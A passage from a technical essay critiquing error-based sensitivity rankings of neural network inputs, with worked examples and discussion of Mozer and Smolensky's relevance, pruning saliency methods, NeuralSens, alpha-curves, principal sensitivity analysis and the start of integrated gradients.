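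Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation and is the natural choice for computing shares. Squaring also prevents it but gives more weight to large terms. Here the third case contributes 0.5 of x3's absolute total of 0.6, or 83 per cent, and 98 per cent of its squared total. With either method, x3 ranks first mainly because the network got one case badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that the shares measure influence.

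### During training or afterwards

Bigus's phrase "over time" and his remark about a by-product suggest that the totals build up during training, but he did not specify this. An analyst could equally compute them after training, in one pass through the data with the weights fixed, and the two methods can rank the inputs differently.

Suppose that earlier in training the example network was the same except that the output weight on its first hidden unit was 1 instead of 2. The residuals for the four cases would then be −1.0, −0.7, −1.0 and −0.6. The absolute totals would be 2.3 for x1, 2.3 for x2 and 1.65 for x3, so x3 would rank last. Adding the finished network's totals to these gives 2.7, 2.7 and 2.25, or shares of 35.3, 35.3 and 29.4 per cent. x3 still ranks last, although it ranks first in the finished network, because the earlier pass had larger errors and so contributes more to the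 sums.

In a real training run, which may include thousands of passes, the totals also depend on the random starting weights, the size of the training steps and the number of passes. Two analysts could arrive at the same finished network through different training runs and report different shares for it.

Summing terms over the course of training is better justified for weights than for inputs. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe Karnin's method for finding weights that a network can do without. It uses the changes in a weight during training to estimate how much the error would grow if that weight were set to zero. Those changes trace a path from the weight's starting value to its final one, along which the error rises or falls. Training does not change the inputs, so a running total of their error terms does not add up to the effect of any change in an input.

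Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know which input or hidden units a network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through all the training cases for every unit, so they approximated it. They imagined multiplying each unit's value by a factor α, which leaves the unit unchanged at α = 1 and removes it at α = 0. They then approximated the relevance by the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1, with its sign reversed. One backward pass gives this derivative for every unit. For an input, the chain rule makes the derivative equal to the input's value times its error term, x_i·e_i.

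Because this derivative fluctuated strongly over time, they kept a decaying average:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × current derivative

The ten most recent updates make up about 89 per cent of such an average, so the early stages of training soon have little effect on it. Mozer and Smolensky also kept the signs, which suits their purpose because a negative relevance suggests that the network would do better without the unit.

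A single pass through a finished network is easier to interpret because all the terms belong to the same function, but the result still depends on when training stopped. Reed and Marks trained many of their networks only until the error fell to a set level, such as when all outputs were within a tolerance of their targets. A stricter tolerance would have left different residuals, which might have changed the shares.

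### Which error function

The derivation above used half the squared residual as the error function, and its derivative with respect to the output is the residual itself. Other error functions have different derivatives, so, as Engelbrecht points out, the equations for the sensitivity of the error must be derived again whenever the error function changes, while those for the sensitivity of the output stay the same.

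Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but measured relevance with the sum of the absolute residuals, because squared error gives a poor estimate of relevance once the outputs are close to their targets. For example, in the first of the four cases above, setting x1 to zero would cut the output from 2.5 to 0.5, yet every error term is zero because the residual is zero.

They demonstrated the problem on a network with four binary inputs, A to D. The output had to be on when A and B were both on and, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. The trained network used one hidden unit for the rule and another for the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 cases and the exception unit for one. Over 100 training runs with different starting weights, the mean relevance based on absolute residuals was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception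 unit. With squared error, the figures were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so that case had the largest residual when training stopped and dominated the total squared error.

Replacing squared error with absolute error reverses the ranking in the example network. The derivative of an absolute residual is 1 if the output is too high and −1 if it is too low, however large the miss. It is undefined at zero, so the first case, where the residual is exactly zero, counts as zero here. The absolute totals become 4 for x1, 4 for x2 and 1.5 for x3, or 42.1, 42.1 and 15.8 per cent. With squared error, x3 ranked first with 42.9 per cent.

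Their solution takes slightly more computation. The network trains on one error function and the ranking uses another, so each needs its own backward pass, and the ranking is no longer quite a by-product of training.

### Units

The normalised totals still depend on the units of the inputs. If the analyst records x3 from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the network needs a first-layer weight of 0.01 on x3 rather than 1 to give the same outputs. Every error term for x3 is then a hundredth of what it was. In general, multiplying an input by c divides its error terms by c and its squared total by c².

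The absolute totals are now 0.4, 0.4 and 0.006, and the shares are 49.6, 49.6 and 0.7 per cent. Input x3 has fallen from first place to almost nothing, although the network makes exactly the same predictions. The final division cannot correct this, because it divides every input's total by the same number.

Multiplying each input's total by that input's standard deviation removes the effect of its units. Recording x3 in hundredths multiplies its standard deviation by 100 and divides its total by 100, so the product stays the same. In the four cases, the standard deviations of x1, x2 and x3 are about 0.33, 0.26 and 0.36, and their scaled shares are 29.6, 22.9 and 47.5 per cent. x1 and x2 were tied before scaling, but x1 now ranks higher because it varies more. With squared totals, the analyst would multiply by the variance instead. If the developer rescaled every input to a standard deviation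 of one before training, the terms need no further adjustment.

The gate that Mozer and Smolensky used also removes the effect of a change of scale, because it multiplies each term by the input's value. In the example network it gives absolute totals of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.53. But the result depends on where the scale's zero is. A temperature of 0 degrees Celsius always contributes nothing, while the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 32 degrees, may contribute a lot. Closing the gate on a Celsius temperature sets it to freezing point, which is an arbitrary way to remove it. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every value leaves it unchanged.

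### Ranking inputs in aluminium smelting

Three years after Bigus's book, Frost and Karri (1999), in *Determining the influence of input parameters on BP neural network output error*, applied a ranking based on backpropagation in heavy industry. Frost worked for Comalco Aluminium at Bell Bay in Tasmania. Neural networks were replacing older statistical models of industrial processes, but it was hard to tell from a network how the inputs related to an output, or whether the chosen inputs had any significant relationship with it.

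Frost and Karri presented a technique for ranking a network's inputs by their influence on its outputs. They introduced it on a sample mathematical function and then considered its use in aluminium smelting. A known function is a sensible first test because an analyst can work out the correct ranking from the formula, which can't be done for a smelter. They concluded that sensitivity analysis on the backpropagation algorithm can estimate how much the inputs influence the output error. However, they had described a need to rank inputs by their influence on the output itself, and that ranking can differ from one based on error.

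## Why the error ranking can differ from the output ranking

Bigus moved from influence on the error to influence on the output in three steps:

1. The error term that reaches an input measures how much that input contributes to the output error.
2. The input with the largest error term has the largest impact on the output.
3. Therefore, the accumulated and normalised terms show how sensitive the modelled function is to each input.

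The claim about contribution is nearly right. The claim about impact on the output, which the conclusion depends on, holds for a single case but can fail when the analyst adds up several cases.

### What an input contributes to an error

An input error term gives the rate at which the error would change if the input changed slightly, not the part of the error that the input caused.

In the third of the four worked cases, the example network gives 0.5 instead of 1.5 because its first hidden unit is switched off. Raising x1 from 0.2 to 1 would switch that unit on and cut E from 0.5 to 0.08, although the term for x1 is zero. Only x3 has a nonzero term, which makes it look like the only source of the error, but it supplies the whole output, and without it E would rise to 1.125.

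The claim is therefore true only for small changes, and only if "contributes to the error" means "can change the error". Under these conditions, it follows directly from the chain rule.

### From the error to the output

An input's error term is the residual times the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In a network with one output, all the inputs in a given case share the same residual. Unless that residual is zero, the input with the largest error term in absolute value also has the largest output derivative in absolute value, and Bigus's inference is valid.

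The trouble starts when the analyst adds up cases, because each has its own residual. The absolute total for input i is

S_i = |r_1|·|s_i1| + |r_2|·|s_i2| + …

where r_p is the residual in case p and s_ip is the output derivative for input i in that case. This is a weighted sum of output derivatives, in which each case counts in proportion to the size of the network's mistake.

In the four worked cases, the residuals are 0, 0.1, −1.0 and −0.1. The third case therefore has 83 per cent of the weight, the second and fourth have about 8 per cent each, and the first has none because the network fits it perfectly. The output derivative for x1 is 2 in every case except the third, where it is 0. For x3 it is 0.5 in all four. The plain average is 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x3, but the weighted average is 0.33 for x1 and 0.5 for x3, which moves x3 into first place. The weighted average leaves out the first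 case even though x1 has a large effect on the output there.

A single wrong target can cause such a reversal. Suppose a clerk typed 1.5 as the target for the third case when the correct figure was 0.5. Correcting the entry makes the residual zero and changes the absolute shares from 28.6, 28.6 and 42.9 per cent to 44.4, 44.4 and 11.1 per cent. This reverses the ranking without any change to the network.

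Scaling every residual by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, because the final division cancels that factor. The residuals also don't affect the shares when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, because the output's derivative with respect to each input is then the same in every case. The two rankings can differ only when the output derivatives vary between cases and the large residuals occur in cases where some of those derivatives are unusually large or small.

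The two rankings are likely to differ in practice. A classifier tends to make many of its mistakes near the border between two classes, where its output is also steepest, so border cases supply most of the error terms. Errors can also be large where the output derivative for an input is too small because the network has failed to learn that input's effect. The error ranking then gives the most weight to the cases in which the input has the least influence on the output.

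Engelbrecht concluded that sensitivity of the error and sensitivity of the output put a network's parameters in the same order. But he was comparing the output derivative with the second derivative of the error, because he took the first to be near zero after training. For E = ½r², the second derivative is

∂²E/∂x_i² = (∂y/∂x_i)² + r·∂²y/∂x_i²

If the residuals are close to zero, the second derivative of E is approximately the squared output derivative, so a perfectly fitted case counts like any other. In the first worked case, E is 0, its lowest possible value, so its first derivative is zero for every input. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.9 still changes the output by 0.2 and raises E to 0.02, which the second derivative reflects. Over the four cases, the second derivatives add up to 12 for x1, 12 for x2 and 1 for x3.

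Engelbrecht's result holds only if the network has converged and the training data has few outliers. Even then, it does not support Bigus's procedure, which accumulates first derivatives.

### Two sums that training drives to zero

Keeping the signs of the terms causes another problem, which worsens as training nears completion. Once training reaches a stationary point, where the derivative of E with respect to every weight and bias is zero, small steps can make no further improvement and the signed totals are zero for every input.

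To see why, start with the biases. Raising the bias of hidden unit j raises the sum inside that unit by the same amount, so the derivative of E with respect to the bias is the unit's error term δ_j added up over the cases. Writing Σ for a sum over the training cases, the signed total for input i is

Σ e_i = w_1i·Σδ_1 + … + w_mi·Σδ_m = w_1i·∂E/∂b_1 + … + w_mi·∂E/∂b_m

An input's error derivative, summed over all cases, is a weighted sum of the error derivatives for the hidden units' biases. If the bias derivatives are all zero, so is the total, however strongly the output depends on the input. Adding a small constant to an input in every case has the same effect as adjusting the hidden units' biases. If such a shift could reduce the error, training would already have adjusted the biases.

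Multiplying each term by the input's value, as Mozer and Smolensky's gate does, leads to a similar result. The derivative of E with respect to the weight w_ji is Σ x_i·δ_j, so

Σ x_i·e_i = w_1i·∂E/∂w_1i + … + w_mi·∂E/∂w_mi

which is also zero at a stationary point. Here the equivalent adjustment is a change of scale, because multiplying an input by 1.01 has the same effect as multiplying its weights by 1.01.

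In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) use the same identity for hidden units in a proof about pruning, which means removing parts of a network. The identity holds throughout training, but the sum is guaranteed to be zero only when the weight derivatives are zero.

A network with no hidden layer is enough to check both results. Suppose it computes y = 3a + b with a bias of zero, and the data are the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. The residual is 0.1 when a and b are equal and −0.1 when they differ. No change to the weights or the bias would reduce the squared error, so this is a stationary point. The terms for a are 0.3 in two cases and −0.3 in the other two, and the terms for b are a third as large. For both inputs, the signed total and the total of term times value are zero. The absolute totals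 are 1.2 for a and 0.4 for b, or 75 and 25 per cent, in the same proportion as the weights.

The cancellations depend on several conditions:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer needs its own bias and its own weight for each input, as in a fully connected layer. Many image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so the sums need not vanish for each pixel.
- The totals must cover the full training set and use the error function that training minimised. The derivatives need not be zero on new data or for another error function.
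- Training must not include a penalty on the weights.

Many developers do use a penalty, often ½λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. The derivative of E with respect to w_ji at a stationary point is then −λ·w_ji rather than zero, which gives

Σ x_i·e_i = −λ·(w_1i² + … + w_mi²)

With the sign reversed, this ranks the inputs only by the squares of their first-layer weights. The plain signed totals are still zero if the penalty does not apply to the biases.

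Training rarely reaches an exact stationary point. Reed and Marks, in their chapter *Pruning Algorithms*, note that stopping early leaves derivatives that are not quite zero, and *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero derivatives are rare in convolutional networks. The signed totals then depend on where training stopped. In the four worked cases, the bias derivative is 0 for the first hidden unit and −0.5 for the second, which is why the signed totals are 0, 0 and −0.5. The last total means that raising the second unit's bias would still reduce the error, not that x3 is the most important input.

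Absolute values or squares avoid the cancellation. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used absolute values to choose which feature maps, or hidden channels, to remove from an image network. They point out that a unit's value times its error derivative averages zero after enough training but still varies from case to case. If these products follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ. In their experiments, pruning by absolute change gave better accuracy than pruning by signed change.

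Later work has kept this approach because it takes little computation. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found such first-derivative estimates comparable to ones that also use second derivatives, and much faster to compute. *DADP* (2026) still scores a connection by the absolute value of the activation entering it times the derivative of the error at the receiving unit. These scores still depend on the network's mistakes, because the residual is a factor in every product.

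### Mozer and Smolensky's experiments

Mozer and Smolensky asked how much the error would grow if a unit were removed, a more definite question than Bigus asked. They called this increase the unit's relevance and estimated it from the derivative of the error with respect to the unit's gate.

One experiment computed both the estimate and the actual value. The network had four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output, and was trained on ten cases. Input A alone determined the correct answer, while B and C were partly correlated with it. The table gives averages over 100 runs with different starting weights.

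| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight into the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Measured relevance | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so B appears to be more than a third as important as A. But removing B hardly changes the error, and the estimate correctly identifies A as the only input that matters. Mozer and Smolensky concluded that the estimate gives the same qualitative picture as the measurement. This is fair when comparing A with the other inputs, but the estimate for A is less than a tenth of the measured value, and B ranks last instead of second. The weights rank all four inputs correctly, although their sizes are out of proportion.

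Saturation probably explains the low estimate for A. A trained output unit is close to its limit, where closing the gate slightly has little effect. The error rises steeply only when the gate is mostly closed, and a derivative taken with the gate fully open does not reflect that rise.

Another experiment tested whether the estimates could be used to find a minimal set of inputs. The network had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, such as whether a train had a long car or white wheels. Six of the features were partly correlated with the direction, and the trained network used nearly all of them. But two features were enough, either long car with triangular load or open car with white wheels. Mozer and Smolensky removed the input with the lowest estimate, retrained the network, and repeated this until two inputs were left.

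In all 100 runs, one of the two sufficient pairs remained. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, so removing inputs at random would succeed in 2 out of 21 runs, or 9.5 per cent. Other trimming procedures tested succeeded in 50 to 90 per cent. The perfect success rate is good evidence that the estimates are useful for trimming, but the network retrained after every removal, so the result does not validate any single ranking of all seven inputs. There was also no single correct ranking, since either pair was sufficient.

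Mozer and Smolensky also trimmed hidden units. In their multiplexor task, two inputs select which of four others the network should copy to its output. Networks with four hidden units failed to learn this within 1,000 passes in 17 per cent of runs, while networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. On random associations between inputs and outputs, starting with six hidden units and trimming to two cut the failure rate from 17 to 8.3 per cent. Mozer and Smolensky did not compare their choices of units with random ones on these tasks, so the results may be due more to the extra units at the start than to the choice of which to remove.

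In 1991, Segee and Carter independently tested the relevance estimate in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*. They trained networks with one input and one output to reproduce a sine wave, then set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the increase in error. A hidden unit's estimated relevance predicted reasonably well how much the error increased when its largest weight was deleted. But the size of the weights predicted relevance just as well, without the extra backward pass. A unit of low relevance could in principle have large weights, but they found that this did not seem to happen in practice. Their networks had only one input, so the result concerns hidden units and does not show how well weights would rank inputs.

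### Why absolute error helps

In Mozer and Smolensky's test with a rule and an exception, squared error ranked the exception unit first because the exception had the largest residual. The cancellation described above is another reason to distrust that ranking. With a single output, a hidden unit's estimated relevance is the negative of its outgoing weight times the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. This value approaches zero for both the rule unit and the exception unit as training converges.

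Measuring relevance with absolute error avoids both problems. Large mistakes get no extra weight, and because training minimises squared error, the derivatives of the absolute error need not be zero when training ends.

In the worked cases, absolute error put x1 and x2 ahead of x3 because it removes the size of the error from the error terms, leaving only the output derivative and a sign. Perfectly fitted cases still contribute nothing, but a case with even a tiny residual contributes in full. If the target in the first case were 2.49 instead of 2.5, the shares of x1, x2 and x3 would be 42.9, 42.9 and 14.3 per cent instead of 42.1, 42.1 and 15.8.

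A sigmoid output unit still saturates when absolute error is used. As its output approaches its limit, its slope shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining distance. Cases the network has learned well therefore still count for less, though the difference is smaller than with squared error.

The error ranking can also go wrong if the analyst keeps the signs of the derivatives, as Mozer and Smolensky did. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero in the four worked cases raises the total absolute error by 4.4, while setting x3 to zero raises it by 1.1. But their derivative estimate, counting the perfectly fitted case as zero, gives −0.2 for x1, −0.4 for x2 and 0.6 for x3. This ranks x3 first and suggests that the network would do better without x1 or x2.

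The estimate fails because the output can pass through the target. In the second case, the output is 0.1 too high, so lowering x1 a little reduces the error, but lowering it to zero leaves the output 1.5 too low. This could not happen in Mozer and Smolensky's networks, whose targets were −1 or 1 and whose outputs stayed between those limits. Their absolute error is always 1 − t·y, which is linear in the output. In a network that predicts prices or temperatures, the output can pass through the target, so the analyst should take the absolute value of each term before adding.

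### Where the model's mistakes are sensitive

The original squared-error terms are still useful for finding where a small change in an input would make the model's error larger or smaller. Suppose applicants report their own incomes to a lender, who suspects that some of the figures are slightly wrong. Among past loans with known results, a large term for income marks an applicant for whom a small correction would change the error considerably, so the lender should check those files first. The extra weight on badly predicted cases helps here, and the sign of each term shows whether a higher or lower income would reduce the error.

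Bigus's chapter summary describes the result more accurately than his main argument does. The summary refers to ranking inputs by their relative contribution to the prediction error, which is fair if "contribution" means how much small changes in an input affect the error. In his main argument, he mistakenly equates this with the sensitivity of the function.

The error terms also don't measure how much an input helps the network predict. To measure that, analysts compare the error under two conditions, such as with and without the input. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) defines the predictive power of a set of inputs as the drop in expected error when the model has those inputs rather than none. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, stresses that each result depends on how the analyst removes the input's information, for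 example by shuffling its values or by refitting the model without it. A case that the network fits perfectly can contribute heavily to these comparisons, even though all its error terms are zero.

### How training leaves its mark on the totals

If the analyst accumulates the terms during training, the totals also depend on the order in which the network learned. For example, suppose a network with no hidden layer computes y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the correct answer is always x1 + x2. The two inputs are uncorrelated, average zero and vary equally, so they are equally important. If the starting weights happen to be w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, training leaves w1 unchanged and raises w2 to 1.

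At each pass, an input's term is the residual times that input's weight. The terms for x1 have their full weight of 1 from the beginning, when the residuals are largest. The terms for x2 start at zero, and by the time w2 is close to 1, the residuals are almost zero. With small training steps, the ratio of the absolute totals over the whole run is 2 to 1, so x1 gets 67 per cent and x2 gets 33. With squared terms, the ratio is 6 to 1. Swapping the two starting weights would reverse the ranking but lead to the same finished network.

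Signed products of term and value give another result. Gradient descent changes each weight by −η times its derivative, where η is the step size. If every step is small and uses the full training set, adding up the products over the whole run gives

−(total of x_i·e_i) = (squared weights at the end − squared weights at the start) / 2η

where the squared weights are those leading out of input i, added together. The total is just the growth in the input's weights, whatever the later layers do with them. In the two-input example, all of it goes to x2, because w1 never changed. The formula does not apply to Mozer and Smolensky's running average, which soon forgets early training and uses absolute error.

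There is still reason to average over a few passes. Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, ranks inputs by the absolute value of term times input and warns that the derivatives can differ greatly from one pass to the next. If a training step goes exactly to the lowest point along its direction, the next gradient is at right angles to the previous one. A ranking from a single pass may therefore depend on when training stopped.

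Mirkes follows an earlier proposal by Gorban to average over several passes. He does this after training the network, when the weights should be changing much less than at the start. Gorban applied the method to 31 American presidential elections, each described by 12 yes-or-no questions, and in several networks pruning left only five inputs.

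## Using the derivative of the output instead

The error ranking goes wrong because every input error term contains the residual. An analyst can remove the residual by starting the backward pass at the output with 1 instead. The rest of the computation stays the same, and it gives the derivative of the output with respect to each input. This requires no targets, so the method also works on new cases whose outcomes are unknown.

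### One backward pass for all the inputs

In a network with one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum at the output, this leaves only the bracket from the formula for the input error term:

∂y/∂x_i = w_1i·v_1·φ′(a_1) + … + w_mi·v_m·φ′(a_m)

In the example network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.2, the derivatives are 2 for x1 and x2 and 0.5 for x3. These are ten times the error terms for that case because its residual was 0.1. A network with several outputs needs one backward pass for each output, starting with 1 at that output and 0 at the others.

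Klimasauskas's two-sided slopes approach these derivatives as the dither shrinks, but one backward pass computes them all without a choice of step size. The two methods can still disagree at a bend. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the two-sided slope for x1 is 1, but the result of the backward pass depends on the slope the software assigns to a ReLU at zero. NeuralSens, the R package by Pizarroso and colleagues, uses 0, which would make x1 look irrelevant there.

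If the output unit is a sigmoid, every derivative contains the factor y(1 − y), where y is the output. All the inputs in a case share this factor, so it doesn't affect their order within the case, but it does affect how much the case counts in an average. The factor is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the output is 0.99, so the first case can count about 25 times as much as the second. This brings back some of the uneven weighting that made the error ranking unreliable. Starting the backward pass at the input to the output sigmoid avoids this.

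Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, in effect used the mean derivative of the total inside the output unit. They derived the full formula for the output's derivative in a network of sigmoid units, then left out the output unit's slope and replaced each hidden unit's slope with its average over the training cases. Because the hidden slopes enter a simple sum, averaging them first gives the same answer as averaging the derivatives. They then divided each input's result by the sum of the absolute results to give signed shares. Earlier measures by Garson and by Yoon and colleagues multiplied the weights between input and output but ignored the slopes of the hidden units.

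Mak and Blanning tried their measure on a network trained on the judgements of 36 business students about whether a firm should launch a new product. It ranked the firm's position in its industry first, as did the two measures based on weights. Two standard statistical methods and a decision-tree method put expected growth in demand first. Nobody knew the correct order, so the comparison could not show which ranking was better.

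### Combining the derivatives over many cases

The next table summarises the output derivatives over the four training cases used for the error ranking.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of mean absolute values | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

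This order reverses the error ranking, in which x3 came first with 42.9 per cent, because every case now counts equally. A mistyped target would not change the result unless it had already affected training.

The mean shows the direction in which an input usually moves the output. Here it equals the mean absolute value because no derivative is negative. In general, though, positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as signed error terms do, so the mean is a poor basis for ranking inputs.

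The standard deviation measures how much an input's effect varies from case to case. It is zero for x3, whose effect never changes, and 0.87 for x1, which has no effect in the third case. An input's effect can vary because the output curves as that input changes, or because another input alters the effect. The standard deviation does not distinguish these causes. For example, if the output is the product of two inputs, it is linear in each, but both derivatives still vary.

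For ranking, analysts use the mean absolute value or the root mean square, neither of which can cancel. The root mean square combines the first two measures:

(root mean square)² = mean² + (standard deviation)²

Here too, squaring gives more weight to large values. Both measures also depend on the units of the inputs, as the error shares did. Multiplying each mean absolute derivative by the input's standard deviation over the four cases changes the shares to 47.0, 36.3 and 16.7 per cent.

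Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, warn about a similar step in common software. Many tools produce an overall ranking by averaging the absolute scores from methods meant to explain single predictions. This average may not describe the whole model well.

### NeuralSens on a known function

NeuralSens computes the derivatives for every case and reports their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. To demonstrate it, Pizarroso and colleagues simulated data from the formula

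Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 + 0.1·noise

and trained a network with ten hidden units on it. They also gave the network a third input, X3, which had nothing to do with Y. All three inputs were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true derivatives are 2·X1 for the first input, −0.5 for the second and 0 for the third, so the results are easy to check.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
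|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

For X1 the correct values are 0, 2 and 2, so the network has learned the function well. Ranking by the mean would put X2 far ahead of X1, because raising X1 lowers Y when X1 is negative and raises it when X1 is positive, and these effects cancel in the mean. Ranking by the root mean square puts X1 first and X3 last. Pizarroso and colleagues take a standard deviation near zero as a sign of a linear effect, but they could not say how near it must be and were still working on a statistical test.

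The package can also plot the derivatives against time. In a network that predicted Madrid's daily electricity demand, the derivative for temperature was negative in winter, when colder weather means more heating, and positive in summer, when hotter weather means more air conditioning. An average over the whole year would hide much of this difference.

To see whether the results depend on the network, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights at each of three sizes, with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. Once a network had enough hidden units to predict Y accurately, the measures hardly varied between networks. They concluded that the derivatives do not depend on the network's structure or training as long as it predicts well enough. This conclusion is too general, because the test used independent inputs. If two inputs are always equal, one network can rely on the first and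 another on the second, and both can predict perfectly with different derivatives.

### Inputs that matter in only a few cases

An average can hide an input that has a strong effect on a small group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, and one input has a derivative of 10 for two of them and 0 for the rest. A second input has a derivative of 1 for everyone. The mean absolute derivatives are 0.2 and 1, so the first input ranks below the second, even though it matters ten times as much for two of the applicants.

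Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, proposed computing a whole series of averages instead of one. If s_1 to s_J are an input's derivatives in J cases, the average for a given α is

M_α = [(|s_1|^α + … + |s_J|^α) / J]^(1/α)

With α = 1 this is the mean absolute derivative, and with α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α increases, the largest derivatives count for more, and in the limit only the single largest remains. Plotting M_α against α gives the input's alpha-curve. For the two inputs in the lender's example, the values are:

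| | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect in two cases | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Same effect in every case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second curve is flat, as it always is when an input has a linear effect and no interactions. The first rises steeply and crosses it, so the ranking depends on how much weight the analyst gives to exceptional cases.

Pizarroso and colleagues used the method on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with a network that predicted how far the disease had progressed after a year. Blood pressure was the fifth most important input at low values of α but the second at high values. They suggested that blood pressure might relate to the disease very differently in some patients. But the top of the curve comes from the single most sensitive patient, so an analyst would have to look at individual cases before concluding that such a group exists.

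Another of their examples shows how a steep derivative can mislead. They generated 50,000 cases from

Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3

with inputs again centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. X3 came out as almost irrelevant by the root mean square, but its alpha-curve rose far above that of X2 at high α. They took this as evidence that X3 is locally important and that changes in it near zero cause large changes in Y. But the derivative for X3 exceeds 2, the derivative for X2, only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero. Moving X3 across that entire band changes Y by less than 0.03. Even moving it from −1 to 1 changes Y by only 0.2, while the same move in X2 changes Y by 4. For most purposes the low rank was right. A rising alpha-curve is a good reason to look at the sensitive cases, but a sweep is still necessary to find out how far the output actually moves.

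The curves also cannot separate an interaction from a bend in the input's own effect, which Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Influential combinations of inputs

All the measures so far score each input separately. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, looked for the combination of inputs to which a network is most sensitive. They multiply the derivatives for every pair of inputs and average the products over the data:

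K_ij = average of (∂y/∂x_i · ∂y/∂x_j)

The entries of the table K with i = j are the mean squared derivatives. The others show whether two inputs tend to push the output in the same direction. If the inputs change together in proportions v_1 to v_n, the mean squared derivative along that direction is the sum of v_i·v_j·K_ij over all i and j. The method finds the proportions that maximize this sum when the squares of the v's add up to 1. These proportions are the leading eigenvector of K, which standard software can compute.

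For the four cases in the example network, K is

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The most influential combination is about 0.70 of x1, 0.70 of x2 and 0.18 of x3, with a mean squared derivative of 6.2, compared with 3 for x1 alone. Raising x1 while lowering x2 by the same amount gives 3 + 3 − 2 × 3 = 0 before scaling, so this combination has no effect. The network responds to x1 and x2 only through their sum, which cannot be seen from their separate scores.

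Koyamada and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognised noisy images of digits made from a few straight edges. The separate scores showed which pixels mattered for each digit. The first eigenvector also gave opposite signs to edges that should be present in the digit and those that should be absent. Later eigenvectors helped tell particular digits apart. For the digit 9, the third was more useful than the first for telling it from a 4, because it put most weight on the top edge, which a 4 lacks.

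The results were harder to interpret for handwritten digits. People write them at different angles and positions, so the same pixel can belong to a different part of the digit in each image. The method suits data in which each input means the same thing in every case. The inputs also need comparable units, because rescaling one can change which combination ranks first.

### When the output has levelled off

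Removing the residual does not solve the problem of saturation. Take a network whose output follows

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

This curve rises steeply and then flattens out. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, nearly all of it in the first half. The derivative is 5e^(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only 0.034 at x = 1. For a case with x = 1, the derivative correctly shows that a slightly different x would hardly change the output, but not that the output is high because of x.

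Suppose the network has a second input z, which adds 0.1·z to the output. At x = z = 1, the derivative of the output with respect to z is 0.1, three times the derivative with respect to x, so z ranks first. Yet setting z to 0 would lower the output by only 0.1, compared with 0.993 for setting x to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treated this as a basic defect. They studied attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. They argued that if two cases differ in only one input and have different outputs, that input should receive a nonzero number. The derivative fails this requirement for the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero.

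### Averaging the derivative along a path

Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a second point for comparison, called the baseline. With one input, the idea follows directly from calculus. The total change in a function equals the change in its input times the average derivative along the way:

f(x) − f(c) = (x − c) · (average derivative between c and x)

where c is the baseline. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) with a baseline of 0, the average derivative between 0 and 1 is 0.993, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 1, gives 0.993. This is the whole rise in the output, although the derivative at the end point is only 0.034.

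With several inputs, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline to the case. Let t be the fraction of the way covered, so that input i is at c_i + t·(x_i − c_i). As t increases, input i changes at the constant rate x_i − c_i. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

(x_1 − c_1)·∂f/∂x_1 + … + (x_n − c_n)·∂f/∂x_n

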